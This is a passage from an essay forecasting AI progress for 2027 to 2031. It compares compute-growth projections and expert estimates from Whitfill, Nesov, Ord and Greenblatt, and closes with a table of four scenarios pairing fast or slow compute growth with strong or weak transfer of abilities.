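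To forecast the slowdown, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's past research spending from tax filings and Epoch AI data and converted it into FLOP. They then extended OpenAI's spending projections, reported by The Information, past 2030 at the 2029–2030 growth rate. From this they estimated a seven-year delay for month-long tasks at 80% reliability, compared with four years at 50%.

The delay is longer at 80% because less of the progress happens before the slowdown. If growth halved at the start of 2028, an ability due one year later would arrive one year late, and one due four years later would arrive four years late. Any broad ability that is still far off in 2028 would be delayed in the same way.

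Halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%, if human researchers also contribute to better methods. The slowdown is larger if extra compute brings diminishing gains in task length, as the data weakly suggest. The delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability then grows from two years to seven.

We can't yet test the main forecast because the projected slowdown is still ahead. But evidence through 2026 casts doubt on the assumption that compute for training and compute for experiments grow together. Anthropic's spending on compute tripled in 2025, while most of its released models stayed below 1e26 FLOP through 2026. Suppose training compute stays flat, compute for experiments triples each year and λ/β is 0.95, an estimate for OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues cite. Horizons would then grow 1.6x a year, about half the 3.3x of the old trend. But METR found that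 Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Methods must have improved faster than the model predicts, either because experiments are more productive or because AI systems have started to do some of the research.

### Nesov's probabilities for each level of compute

Nesov has tied his forecasts most directly to levels of compute. They concern AGI, a higher bar than broader reasoning gains, so their shape over time is more relevant here than the probabilities themselves. In 2025 he gave roughly these figures:

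| Period | Further growth in compute | Probability that AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 to 2027 | 10x | 10% |
| 2028 to about 2030 | another 10x | 20% |
| 2030 to 2045 | another 1,000x | 50% |
| After 2045 | | 20% |

Each tenfold increase in compute has a 10% to 20% chance of success, with no special threshold. The probability is concentrated in the early years because compute grows faster then. The first 30% falls within about six years, and the next 50% is spread over fifteen. Nesov also expected success to be more likely early in the 2030s than later, since several years of failure at a given level of compute would make success at that level less likely.

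By March 2026 he had moved his median from about 2034 to 2032–2033, as he explained in *Sparks of RSI*, a forum discussion about AI systems that build better AI systems. He now put the probability at about 10% a year for 2027–2032, notably less for 2032–2038 and even less after that. One reason for the change was that models as small as DeepSeek-V3 could reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad with enough reasoning training. He concluded that such training does more than elicit existing abilities, and that it would bring in the revenue to pay for larger systems. He also expected Nvidia's Rubin chips to be much faster in 8-bit arithmetic than he had assumed, which would keep compute growing on trend.

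The Olympiad results are good evidence that reasoning training can produce deep skill in mathematics, but they aren't evidence about whether that skill transfers to other domains. Nesov acknowledges that the skills reasoning training produces are very uneven. Later in 2026 he lowered his compute estimates after Anthropic's disclosure. If the chance of a breakthrough depends on the compute developers actually use, he should move some of his probability to later years because the 2026 runs were small. He may not agree, because most of that probability rests on breakthroughs and unexpected results of scaling, and researchers can find breakthroughs in smaller experiments too.

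Nesov also expects models' abilities to improve more slowly as growth in model size slows. The step from Sonnet to Fable took about a year, and he thinks the next two steps of that size might not come until 2028 and 2032.

### Gains that make each answer more expensive

Ord thinks that once reasoning training can no longer grow cheaply, further gains will come largely from letting models reason for longer, which makes each answer more expensive. Broader abilities could still appear, but only customers with valuable problems would pay for them. How soon these abilities spread would then depend less on the size of the largest training run than on the number and price of chips available to serve users.

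The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell sharply, and Mythos Preview, probably with a larger base model, scored well above Anthropic's earlier trend. Pretraining therefore still brings gains that don't require longer answers. But Anthropic's internal use of Claude is growing fast, and that use is inference, so even its research increasingly depends on running models. A proper test of Ord's view would require knowing how many tokens 2026 models need for a typical professional task, which companies don't publish.

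### Practice tasks as the main limit

If Barnett and colleagues are right that models need thousands of varied environments, the supply of new kinds of tasks matters more than the supply of chips. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) makes a more pessimistic version of this argument. Companies pay doctors and other experts to write questions and example reasoning for particular skills, much as programmers once wrote expert knowledge into software by hand. If models need this much help with each skill, they still lack the general ability to learn that AGI would require.

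Nesov calculates that a developer running a gigawatt of chips for three months could train a model on about a billion tasks. The run would cost about $3 billion, which pays for 300 trillion tokens at $10 per million, assuming the model makes 16 attempts at each task and writes 20,000 tokens per attempt. DeepSeek-R1 was trained on about 600,000 tasks. People can't write a billion tasks, so models would have to create most of them. Until models can do that, more chips alone would not broaden training much.

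Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) that better RL environments are unlikely to cause a sudden jump. Companies were already improving them in 2024 and 2025, so the existing trend includes those gains. If errors in training runs were cutting developers' effective compute by a factor of four, fixing them would bring only about half a year of progress, and he doubts that better execution would bring more than that.

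He also thinks companies can afford far more tasks. A billion dollars buys a million environments at $1,000 each, and training on a single difficult one may cost $10 to $1,000 in compute. Developers with more money for chips will therefore usually have more money for tasks. He guesses that models could build good environments mostly by themselves once they can complete 24-hour tasks with 80% reliability, which he expected around 2028. If he is right, varied tasks could become plentiful at about the same time as much larger runs, and it would be hard to tell which had broadened the models' abilities.

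Chess gives some support to the view that tasks are the limit. A forum reader pointed out that Gemini 3 Pro, one of the strongest models of late 2025, was rated only 1,033 on a leaderboard for language models, compared with about 1,500 for a modest club player. Chess rewards careful reasoning, as mathematics does, so strong transfer from mathematics should have produced a higher rating. Chess is only one game, but it would be an easy test for the larger models of 2027, provided their developers don't train them on it.

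### AI systems that speed up research

If AI systems take over AI research, it may matter much less whether raw compute grows 2.5x or 3.55x a year. Greenblatt's median estimate in the Redwood Research essay is that better methods would increase effective compute about a millionfold in the first year after full automation, which equals five years of progress at the recent rate of 15x a year. He converts this to a thousand times more copies of the AI, each about four times faster and 7 standard deviations more capable.

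Forecasters disagree about when this could happen. In 2025 Greenblatt thought full automation within three years was pretty unlikely if progress stayed on trend. A participant in *Sparks of RSI* estimated that AI was already making researchers about 20% faster in February 2026 and expected AGI before 2028. Replying to a similar argument, Nesov said that automated research was the most plausible cause of AGI in 2026 or 2027, but that this did not make AGI by then more likely.

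Faster research might also fail to broaden abilities. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) disputes the common inference that automating AI research would soon lead to superintelligence across all fields. The objection is serious because much of AI research consists of writing code and running experiments with measurable results, so a model could become excellent at it without getting better at management or law. Nesov describes a slower possibility, in which AI systems build their successors but models acquire important new skills only between releases, which would let them eventually learn almost anything, but not quickly.

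METR's report on Anthropic is the strongest evidence from 2026 that research by AI systems is already making progress depend less on the size of training runs. But Anthropic's total compute grew rapidly over the same period, and its researchers needed much of it for experiments. The report also doesn't separate broad gains from gains in coding.

### Four cases for 2027 to 2031

The table combines fast or slow compute growth with strong or weak transfer. In the fast cases, the compute used in the largest training runs grows 3.55x a year through 2030. In the slow cases, it grows 2.5x a year until the end of 2029 and 1.4x a year after that.

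The two paths will be hard to tell apart at first, because at the end of 2028 they differ by a factor of only a little over three, less than the correction Nesov made to his estimate for the Opus 4 models. By the end of 2030 they differ by a factor of about 12. Developers or independent testers could detect transfer sooner by measuring performance in fields that the training left out, which the table calls unpractised fields.

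Rapid research by AI systems could produce the gains in any row earlier, without larger training runs. The compute dates would then be a poor guide to when the gains arrive, but the tests for transfer would still work.

| Case | Prediction for 2027 to 2031 | Observation that would distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast compute, strong transfer | Each larger base model improves unpractised fields, with the largest gains from about 2028 to 2030 | After the same reasoning training, a model with ten times the pretraining compute gains clearly more in unpractised fields |
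| Fast compute, weak transfer | Mathematics and code improve quickly, and other fields follow one at a time as developers obtain tasks and graders | Runs pass 100 times Grok 4 around 2029, but unpractised fields barely improve |
| Slow compute, strong transfer | Broad gains begin by 2028 with smaller base models, then slow down after 2029 | Unpractised fields improve along with reasoning training, although no run reaches 100 times Grok 4 before 2031 |
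| Slow compute, weak transfer | Gains stay concentrated in checkable work and slow down there too, and most broad gains come after 2031 | Runs stay below 100 times Grok 4 until 2031, and other fields improve only where developers pay for new tasks |
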